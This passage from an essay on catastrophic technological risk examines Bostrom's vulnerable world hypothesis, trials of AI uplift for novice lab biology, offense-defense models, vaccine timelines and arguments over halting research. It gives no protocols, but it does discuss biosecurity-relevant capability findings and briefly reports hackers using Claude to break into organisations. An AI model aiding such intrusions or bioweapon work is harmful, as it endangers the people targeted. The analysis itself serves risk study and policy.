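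The story supports Joy's fear but raises a problem for his remedy. By the time Szilard understood the danger, he already had the knowledge. Before his walk, a ban would have had to cover all of nuclear physics, since nobody could tell which part would lead to a bomb. Limiting "certain kinds of knowledge" works only if researchers have some warning of what they will find. Bostrom accepts that each ball's colour is a complete surprise in the simple version of his urn, and he suggests imagining balls whose texture hints at their colour.

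Sometimes there are clues that a line of research may be dangerous. Bostrom would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly make up for nuclear bombs being easier to build. But he calls relinquishment in general "exceedingly unpromising".

The hypothesis itself is more exact than the urn. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in this condition while three things are true:

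- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

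Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts more than a decade. He set the threshold far short of extinction because he thought the danger of an event this size would be enough to justify drastic changes in government. His remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, have dangers of their own.

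Joy's argument concerns inventions that let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Bostrom says that the more destructive such an invention is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a biological agent able to kill billions from one release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one group would need to succeed only once. The biological agent differs from the nuclear device in that it can replicate itself, a difference Joy had already pointed out.

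Keeping knowledge from small groups would not protect against every black ball. Better ways of finding submarines might tempt a nuclear power to strike first, and if the climate had been much more sensitive, ordinary people's emissions might have ruined civilisation.

An accident could also be enough. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, the physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they got this calculation wrong rather than the one about the atmosphere. The episode is better evidence for irreversible harm than Joy's mosquitoes, since experts made a large error about a new technology while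 believing they had allowed for error.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The table's p of one in ten million assumes that exactly one person in a million is willing and that each has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in any year. Both numbers are guesses, and Bostrom offers no survey or count. He does note that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the motive exists.

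He also estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from these inventions by only 5 or 10 percent. A black ball might need one willing person or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the halving prevents disaster in about 10 percent of cases if the range spans three powers of ten, and 5 percent if it spans six. The formula is more hopeful when few people are capable, because halving p then halves the risk. This assumes that one success is enough and that successes are rare.

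Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable, given the evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that people keep warning that small groups can do ever more damage, with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but that he had yet to see anyone show data with such a trend. It is fair to ask this of Joy, who claimed that the change was already under way. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, whose hypothesis is about inventions nobody has made. In 1932, a graph of past attacks would not have shown whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make, though the historical record can't do much to confirm Bostrom's hypothesis either.

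Hanson worried more broadly that "bad cases make bad law", and that people who plan policy around extreme and unlikely scenarios may choose badly. The problem is serious here because the probabilities are guesses and the proposed remedies would affect everyone.

### What novices can do with the knowledge

Researchers can partly test the claim that knowledge alone is enough by giving novices extensive information and observing what they can do in a laboratory. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make this a demanding test because they can answer questions as a user works. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

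AI models help novices a lot with biology problems done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate, and on three of the four sets that had expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

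Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) observes that textbooks alone cannot teach someone to work out why a delicate virology experiment failed and how to fix it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for this lack of practice. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39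 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The five tasks together modelled the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Participants got no instruction apart from safety training. They were given goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask other people for help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

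The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit, but the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

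The other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the internet group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance, though several alternative models gave similar estimates.

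The trial's main weakness was that few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that AI made no difference.

The conditions also differed from those an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks, so their success does not show that they could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and were working for hourly pay and a bonus, while someone with a strong motive might try for years.

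The internet group's results bear on Joy's premise as much as the AI group's do. Its 76 members could look up almost anything in print or on video, but for 71 of them knowledge alone was not enough to complete the central tasks. The other five completed the tasks without a teacher, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without one. A success rate this low is reassuring about any particular novice, but much less so about a population of millions.

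Later work has made the trial less comforting. Joe Torres, one of its senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent incorrect advice, such as recommendations for the wrong pieces of DNA. Some novices may therefore have failed because they had bad information, even where their manual skills were good enough. Rodriguez and his colleagues also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Another laboratory trial would be needed to show whether better advice leads novices to finish more of the work.

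Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, based on the roughly sixty years of laboratory experience they and their co-authors have between them. It fits the trial's surprisingly high success rate in growing cells. Results on the trial's difficult tasks may be a poor guide to how an attacker who chose an easier route would fare.

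Making novices more capable would not raise the total risk by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These figures are consistent if novices account for a quarter of the present risk, since five times a quarter plus the other three quarters is two. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and their answer, like Bostrom's one in a million, is a judgement about something nobody has observed.

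Automation could reduce the need for skill more directly. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI systems turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with the laboratory. But if such laboratories become common, users could rely on the machines for the skill that Kaczynski lacked, and the number of capable people would depend heavily on whom the owners allow to use them.

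## Whether defences can keep up with dangers

The number of people able to cause a catastrophe would matter much less if defences reliably stopped them. Technological embrace depends on the hope that such defences can be built, and on the premise that knowing how to create a danger also helps people defend against it. A virologist who learns how a virus enters human cells, for example, learns something about both making the virus more dangerous and blocking it. If the premise holds, a society that banned such knowledge would lose its defence against anyone who ignored the ban and used the knowledge to make a weapon.

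Research into a danger helps people defend against it in much of medicine and computer security, but not in every field. Physicists have understood nuclear bombs since 1945, yet no city has a reliable defence against them. Some defences also need no knowledge of the specific danger. An air filter catches a virus whether or not anyone has studied it, so a country could stop research into making pathogens deadlier and still improve its filters. Even where research does help, the defence has to work well enough and arrive soon enough.

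### Active shields

Drexler proposed the most ambitious defence, the active shield, which *Engines Of Creation* defines as any automated or partly automated system that protects people without threatening anyone. His example was missile defence. The system would detect a launch, assess whether it looked like a first strike and try to shoot the missiles down. If it fired only at massive flights of missiles, nobody could use it to attack. Its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. It would then protect both sides, as a sea or a mountain range did in earlier wars, and no general would command it day to day.

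Drexler thought a group of democracies could build such a shield alone and let other countries inspect it, or build it jointly with its rivals. He admitted it might not be practical before assemblers existed. But he doubted treaties could control nanotechnology, and he expected experience with missile shields to help in building the later shield against dangerous replicators. Kurzweil later discussed a similar force of "police" nanobots, which Verdoux calls blue goo because it would destroy gray goo. A more recent chapter, Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, discusses Drexler's idea under the name "multipolar active shields".

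Defending against replicators is harder than Drexler's comparison with missile defence suggests. A missile shield can safely ignore anything smaller than a mass launch, which makes false alarms rare. A shield against replicators has to act on the first few, before they multiply, and tell them apart from bacteria, pollen and every permitted machine. Lowering the threshold for action catches more replicators early but also makes the shield more likely to attack something harmless.

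Joy's main complaint was that nothing could prevent Drexler's shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. This claim is too strong, since he gives no argument that every possible shield would fail in this way. Human immune systems sometimes attack the body, as in multiple sclerosis, but people are still much better off with one, since a baby born with almost no immune system usually dies within a year or two without treatment.

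The comparison with the body still supports Joy in one respect. A species can survive even if immune systems sometimes kill their own hosts, because it has many members. There is only one biosphere, so a shield for it would have to be far more reliable than any immune system, and its builders could hardly test it at full scale first.

Defensive software has itself caused widespread disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments, although there was no attacker. People repaired the machines within days or weeks, and most customers kept the software.

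Joy gave no dates to support his claim that defences would come too late. He quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on the danger from the shields themselves. Clarke had heard some of the discussions about President Reagan's plan for missile defence. He thought that a local system might, at vast expense, stop all but a few percent of missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. He suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, and that developing it would also produce weapons that made missiles look primitive.

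Clarke's point about side effects is plausible for nanotechnology, since anyone who can build a machine to hunt replicators can probably build a replicator. It is much weaker for other defences, such as stockpiling masks or improving ventilation, which don't require anyone to invent a new weapon. Joy was right to distrust a single vast shield, but he treated the failure of that idea as if it ruled out defence in general.

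### The computer virus as a test case

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. They are artificial, copy themselves and did not exist a few decades before he wrote. When they first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, companies and programmers built what he called an immune system, and he put the remaining damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks.

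Kurzweil gave no figures for the damage or the benefit, so his fraction can be checked only roughly. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread by itself from Ukraine through company networks around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. World output that year was roughly $80 trillion. If computers and networks contributed a tenth of that, Kurzweil's limit of a tenth of 1 percent would be $8 billion for the year, less than the estimated damage from NotPetya alone. The assumed tenth is a guess, and probably a low one, because people get many benefits from computers that economic output doesn't measure. His fraction may well be right for an ordinary year.

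More recent losses come mostly from other kinds of attack. The FBI's report for 2024 counted $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported from internet crime, mostly from fraud such as fake investments, which doesn't require a program that copies itself. This is consistent with Kurzweil's belief that defenders had contained viruses, but it also suggests that attackers had moved on to deceiving people, whose weaknesses are harder to fix than those of software.

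Kurzweil also left out the cost of the defences. The research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that the world would spend $213 billion on information security that year, about twenty times the damage from NotPetya. If, as before, computers account for a tenth of world output, that is nearly 2 percent of their contribution. Spending 2 percent to protect the rest is still a very good bargain, but it is roughly twenty times the cost that Kurzweil's figure implies.

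The obvious objection is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but Kurzweil thought this strengthened his case. He argued that because viruses are not deadly, people release them more freely and others respond in a fairly relaxed way. If something could kill on a large scale, he expected far fewer people to release it and the response to be "vastly more intense".

He is probably right about both, but effort was only one reason the defence worked. The owner of an infected computer can erase it and restore the files from a copy. Programmers can study a new virus, write a repair and send it to millions of machines in a day. Above all, they had thousands of small failures to learn from. None of this applies to a pathogen, which infects people who have no backup, or to a weapon so destructive that nobody would get the chance to learn from the first failure. A more intense response may shorten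 the delay before a defence is ready, but it won't remove it.

### What decides the balance

Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends partly on cost. An attacker can choose one target and one method, while a defender may have to cover all of them. If each extra missile costs less than the interceptor needed to stop it, a country can overwhelm a missile shield by building more missiles. Even a cheap and perfect defence gives no protection until it is built. The balance also depends on how much failure people can survive, since a defence against extinction has to work every time, while a bank can tolerate one that sometimes fails.

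The balance can also change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In both, they found that growing investment by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. On a thinly guarded border, more troops on both sides let the attacker exploit the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to fill the gaps, adding more on both sides makes an invasion harder.

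A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. Each finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw he finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if he has found it and the defender has not, which has probability p(1 − p), so on average he has 100p(1 − p) usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance that he has at least one |
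|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws. After that it helps the defender, who has already repaired most of what the attacker discovers. This is encouraging for advocates of embracing dangerous technology, because a race can end in the defender's favour even if both sides have identical tools.

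The last column is less encouraging, because even when each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of having one that works. That may be acceptable for a business that can survive an occasional break-in, but not where one usable flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the model, the number of flaws is also fixed and repairs are immediate, whereas real programmers add flaws when they write new code, and many owners install repairs late or never.

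Automated tools are now moving software towards the lower rows of the table. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. The 11 they found but did not repair matter because an attacker only needs to find a flaw, while a defender has to fix it without breaking the program. Attackers have similar tools. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a few.

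Biology is further than software from the point where more effort favours the defender. Defenders cannot update every human body to remove a weakness, and they cannot work through every possible pathogen. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that genetic medicine would lead to better cures and vaccines, but that there was no guarantee defence would keep pace.

### How long a vaccine takes

The fastest large-scale vaccine effort so far, against COVID-19, gives an idea of the delay. Scientists published the genome of the virus, SARS-CoV-2, on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. On 2 December, Britain became the first country to authorise a vaccine that had completed a large trial, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. This was 326 days after the genome was published, far faster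 than for any earlier vaccine against a new disease.

By then countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths, and the true number was higher. Vaccination later saved millions of lives, but the disease killed perhaps one in a hundred or fewer of the people it infected, and societies could keep running while they waited for a vaccine. If the virus had killed a third of those infected, the vaccine would still have taken months, and the people who test and manufacture vaccines would have been dying or staying at home.

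Designing the vaccine took only days, so knowing more about pathogens could hardly have sped that up. Nearly all of the 326 days went on testing the vaccine, building the means to manufacture it and getting approval. Someone who wants faster vaccines should therefore spend on factories, trials and regulators, none of which requires dangerous research. More's argument that defenders need the most advanced knowledge is right about the vaccine's design, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the work.

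In 2021 CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccine research, proposed cutting the whole process to 100 days, and the G7 governments backed the goal. How much that would help depends on how fast a disease spreads. If cases doubled every week and nothing slowed them, 1,000 cases would become about 16 million in 14 weeks. Starting from a single case, the total would exceed the world's population in 33 weeks, well before day 326. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, so these numbers are not forecasts. But they show that a defence that starts only after an attack needs help from defences already in place, such as masks, clean air and early detection, which can slow a disease that nobody has identified yet.

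A deliberate attack could be even harder to defend against. Nobody designed the virus that causes COVID-19 to evade vaccines, but an attacker could choose a pathogen because existing vaccines fail against it, or release more than one. The modified mousepox virus, which killed half of the vaccinated mice, shows that a change to a virus can defeat a vaccine even when nobody intended it to.

### Adding a defence to the access calculation

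The earlier calculation of risk from N capable people can include a defence. If each person would cause a catastrophe in a given year with probability p, and a defence independently stops a share s of the attempts, the yearly risk becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − s))^N.

The table keeps p at one in ten million, which is as arbitrary as before.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | One year, no defence | One year, 99% stopped | One year, 99.9% stopped | A century, 99% stopped | A century, 99.9% stopped |
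|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 1% | 0.1% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | More than 99.9% | 9.5% | 1% | More than 99.9% | 63% |

A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts to cause a catastrophe greatly reduces the risk in any one year, but a hundredfold increase in the number of capable people would exactly cancel that reduction. If access keeps growing, the defence has to keep improving just to hold the risk steady. Even if access stops growing at ten million people, the risk over a century with this defence is the same as the risk in one year without it.

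Assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently overstates the protection a defence gives. Attackers look for whatever the defence misses, and once one of them finds a way round it, others can copy the method. Suppose there are ten million people and a defence that stops 99.9 percent of attempts in most years, but in one year out of twenty somebody publishes a way to defeat it completely. The average yearly risk is then about 3.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Almost all of that risk comes from the bad years, so strengthening the defence in the other years would achieve very little. Several unrelated defences would help much more, because one discovery would be unlikely to defeat them all.

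Screening DNA orders is a real defence that falls short of the table's 99 percent. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins, and found that screening programs missed many of the new variants. The programs' makers quickly improved them, and the improved programs caught on average about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. But nobody made the proteins to test whether they worked, and an attacker could also look for a company that doesn't screen.

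### Whether a defence only restores lost safety

Verdoux accepts that people may build successful defences, but he objects to calling the result progress. Nobody needs blue goo today, because there is no gray goo. If engineers create the danger and then a shield that defeats it, people end up roughly as safe as before, but with more to worry about and an expensive, complicated system to maintain. He compares this to taking a huge leap back and then a giant leap forward.

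Verdoux's argument is a sound objection to counting each defence as a gain in safety while ignoring that an earlier technology created the danger. People usually end up slightly less safe than they were before that technology, because defences are imperfect and can fail. But the argument gives no reason to refuse a defence once the danger exists. Nor does it show that people should have avoided the original technology, which may have brought benefits unrelated to safety.

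It also fails where a defence protects people against older dangers. Smallpox, a natural disease, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Vaccination eradicated it, leaving people safer than they were before vaccines. A factory built to respond to engineered pathogens could also make vaccines against natural ones. Similarly, Bostrom thinks inventions that help attack and defence equally can still reduce natural hazards.

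Verdoux compares the defended world with one in which nobody creates the danger, but this comparison is only useful if people can choose the second world. He doesn't think they can, because he argues in the same paper that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground and raise the risk further. His objection is therefore mainly about how to describe history. A reader who thinks relinquishment is possible can use the objection to argue for it, but Verdoux does not.

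### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in his 2002 paper on existential risks, aims to build defences before the dangers arrive. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial value, and that a single breach of a ban on replicators that can spread in nature could be fatal. But people can influence how quickly different technologies develop, and sometimes which comes first. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the danger from others.

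His main example was nanotechnology. A destructive nanobot seemed considerably easier to build than a global immune system against it, so the nanobot would naturally come first and leave the world vulnerable until the defence was ready. It would be better to have the defence in place before many independent powers had the weapon. In biology, he wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible.

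Suppose a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening in each year that a danger exists without a defence. A ten-year gap between the danger and the defence then carries a total risk of about 40 percent. Bringing the defence forward by four years and delaying the danger by four cuts the gap to two years and the risk to about 10 percent. In this example, a year of delay reduces the risk exactly as much as a year of acceleration, so people who disagree about whether technology can be slowed can still agree on speeding up the defence.

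Choices about which technology to develop first are open to dispute, including Bostrom's. He wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the time between dangerous replicators and defences against them. He also thought nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. But badly programmed superintelligence was fourth on his list of ways the world might suddenly end, so his ordering makes sense only if people must face that danger eventually, as he believed.

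Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned the idea into a more general rule for governments and funders. Besides defences, they would favour safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. Wind and solar power are substitutes for coal, and Merkle's broadcast architecture would be a substitute for free-living replicators. They also argued that changing the order in which technologies are developed can help even after a harmful one has begun to spread, as with the push for low-emission energy. This is a reply to fatalists who think it is always too late, but the damage from emissions builds up over decades, and late action would help much less against a technology that could do all its damage at once.

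Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The d also stands for "decentralized" and "democratic". He wanted to speed up defences against disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation, and he preferred ones that people can use without a powerful authority in charge. For example, a school can clean its indoor air without monitoring anyone. Bostrom's later remedy of much stronger policing would protect people by giving governments more power, which Buterin wanted to avoid.

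Defensive acceleration is easier to support than relinquishment because hardly anyone objects to protections such as better air filters. But it speeds up defences without slowing dangerous technology, and if both speed up equally, the gap between them stays the same. Buterin recognised this in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he discussed legal liability for AI and, if that was not enough, a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for it.

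Governments can also delay defences. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using messenger RNA, the technology behind the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccines. The department said the vaccines did not protect well enough against infections of the upper airways and that it would fund other kinds. The decision slowed work on the type of vaccine with the fastest record against a new virus. Plans that rely on defences arriving before dangers need to account for the possibility that officials will disagree about which defences to build.

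### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

All of this assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous and which protect. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, denied this in *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), his reply to Joy in MIT Technology Review. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to divide the cost of a $2 million processor, and the American military built the Arpanet so that contractors could share machines, but both succeeded because they let people share information. Radar began as a tool of war and became essential to air travel. Dertouzos added that Joy wanted people to judge inventions that didn't exist, when they can't even agree in hindsight whether cars have been good for society.

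In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil agreed that Joy's remedy was wrong but called Dertouzos's reason irrelevant. He wrote that people don't have to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in every college biotechnology laboratory being able to make self-replicating pathogens.

Kurzweil's argument was the stronger one in this exchange. Dertouzos's examples show that people fail to predict the best uses of an invention, but they don't show that people miss obvious dangers. Radar detected enemy aircraft, as its designers intended, before it guided airliners. Dertouzos's claim that the early assessment of an innovation is "unrelated to the outcome" is therefore too strong even for his own cases. It would also undermine the case for embracing dangerous technology, because no one could promise that research would produce a defence in time if its results were unforeseeable.

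Dertouzos answered that a technology is like an axe, which can build a house or kill an enemy. He thought the ratio of good to evil uses matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same through the ages. He may be right about the ratio, but the harm can still grow enormously if the tool becomes a thousand times more destructive or a thousand times more people have it. He also advised staying vigilant and stopping when danger is imminent, but this requires the foresight he said people lack, and it leaves very little time to act.

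Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, make a more moderate criticism of prophecy. They agree that self-replicating technologies pose a serious challenge, but argue that technological prophets have tunnel vision and, by leaving out the social context, make threats look larger and solutions smaller. This is a fair criticism of Joy, who thought a good deal about how inventions might spread and much less about how laws, habits and institutions might change in response. But it does not show that society will respond fast enough.

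Unintended harms are the hardest to foresee. Verdoux thinks that differential development may give some protection against dangers people can anticipate, such as gray goo, but none against those they can't. He notes that early supporters of the petrol car argued it would reduce pollution by ridding the streets of horse manure. They were choosing a cleaner substitute, much as Sandbrink and colleagues recommend. The car did remove the manure, but it also put lead and carbon dioxide into the air. Verdoux asks what nanotechnology's equivalent of global warming will be, and accepts that nobody can answer.

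That is a good reason to check the effects of a favoured technology after people start using it, and to be ready to change course, but a poor reason to stop trying to choose. Drexler wanted better methods of judging technical facts to help people make such choices. He proposed a "fact forum", in which each side of a dispute would list the facts it thought most important and then argue over them before a referee, with cross-examination as in a court. He expected one of the questions people faced to be whether a particular active shield would be safe. Such a forum could expose a bad prediction earlier, but it could not reveal a danger that neither side had thought of.

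### Tools that serve both sides

Many tools help attackers and defenders alike, which makes it hard to decide which tools should be developed first. A program that finds software flaws is equally useful to people fixing the software and people attacking it. A machine that makes DNA can supply a vaccine developer or someone building a pathogen. Bostrom called a development neutral if it helps both sides equally, unless a responsible country makes it, in which case he thought it was an advantage. This exception is not much help in practice, because nearly every country considers itself responsible and could use the exception to justify going first.

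Some technologies are clearly more useful for defence than for attack. Air filters, masks and security patches are hard to use to hurt anyone. They are the best candidates for acceleration, because a mistake about them would waste money but do little other harm. Vaccines are also mainly defensive, although the research behind them can include work on how pathogens escape immunity.

The effect of the tools in between often depends on who gets them first. Security researchers who find a serious flaw commonly tell the software's maker privately and publish later, which gives defenders time to repair it. Wittmann and Horvitz's group did something similar by warning the makers of DNA-screening programs before publishing, and by limiting who could see the most sensitive details. A neutral tool favours defence while such a head start lasts, but the head start has to last longer than the repair takes.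 Software may take days to repair, while a vaccine that takes 326 days needs a head start of most of a year.

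## Whether a halt could be agreed and enforced

Defenders get a head start only if somebody else waits. Under Joy's relinquishment and Bostrom's slowing of dangerous technologies alike, people who could build something valuable have to hold back, and their rivals have to believe that they are doing so. Critics give four reasons why this can't work or would do harm:

- The technology is inevitable.
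- A halt needs the agreement of the whole world, which nobody can get.
- If only some people stop, they leave the technology to the least careful.
- Enforcing a halt would take a tyranny.

More and Kurzweil often run these together. But each depends on a different premise, and some are much stronger than others.

### Whether the technology is inevitable

Kurzweil called nanotechnology "simply the inevitable result of a persistent trend toward miniaturization". He assumes that people want each step for its own sake, so the technology will arrive even if nobody sets out to build it. This is plausible for a field as broad as nanotechnology, since a company making smaller chips has no reason to stop, but much less plausible for a particular design such as a free-living replicator. Nobody makes one as a by-product of better chips, and Kurzweil himself thought engineers could decline to make one.

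Bostrom makes a more general claim in several works, including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). As worded in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, the claim is that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, unless they stop scientific and technological development. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, give a narrower version that covers only important, basic capabilities. The narrower version is easier to believe, because many possible machines are so useless that nobody may ever build them.

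The completion conjecture is a weaker objection to a halt than it first appears. "Eventually" could mean ten years or ten thousand, and a moratorium only has to last until a defence is ready. The conjecture also applies only if the world keeps doing research. It is strongest against a permanent ban on one technology while other research continues, because progress in neighbouring fields will keep making the banned technology easier to build. That is a problem for Joy, whose proposal had no end date. Bostrom, who proposed the conjecture, argued that even if every possible technology were bound to arrive, the timing would still affect whether a defence was ready and what sort of society received it.

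Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. They count a delay that can't last forever as no delay, and they assume that nothing can hold AI back if it is profitable. Her best counterexample is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. She also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution or for ethical reasons, such as nuclear power and human cloning.

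Penicillin shows that a huge need doesn't guarantee quick development. But few people in 1928 knew how valuable the mould that produces it was, whereas companies and governments often know what they would gain from a technology they are asked to give up.

Cremer and Kemp criticise the dominant outlook in existential risk research, which they call the "Techno-Utopian Approach", because it often seems to assume technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. They say it treats dangerous inventions as if they came from outside society, so scholars study how to survive them and seldom ask who is funding them or why. Some writers hold that progress can't be stopped, others that military and economic competition selects the most powerful technologies, and others that trying to control technology is a poor use of effort. Cremer and Kemp object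 that all three views end up dismissing the option of stopping.

They also suspect that some claims that a halt is impossible reflect what researchers want. Bostrom defines existential disaster to include permanent stagnation, so a researcher who accepts his definition has a reason to dislike a halt even if it is feasible. This is a good reason to examine claims of impossibility closely, but it doesn't make them false.

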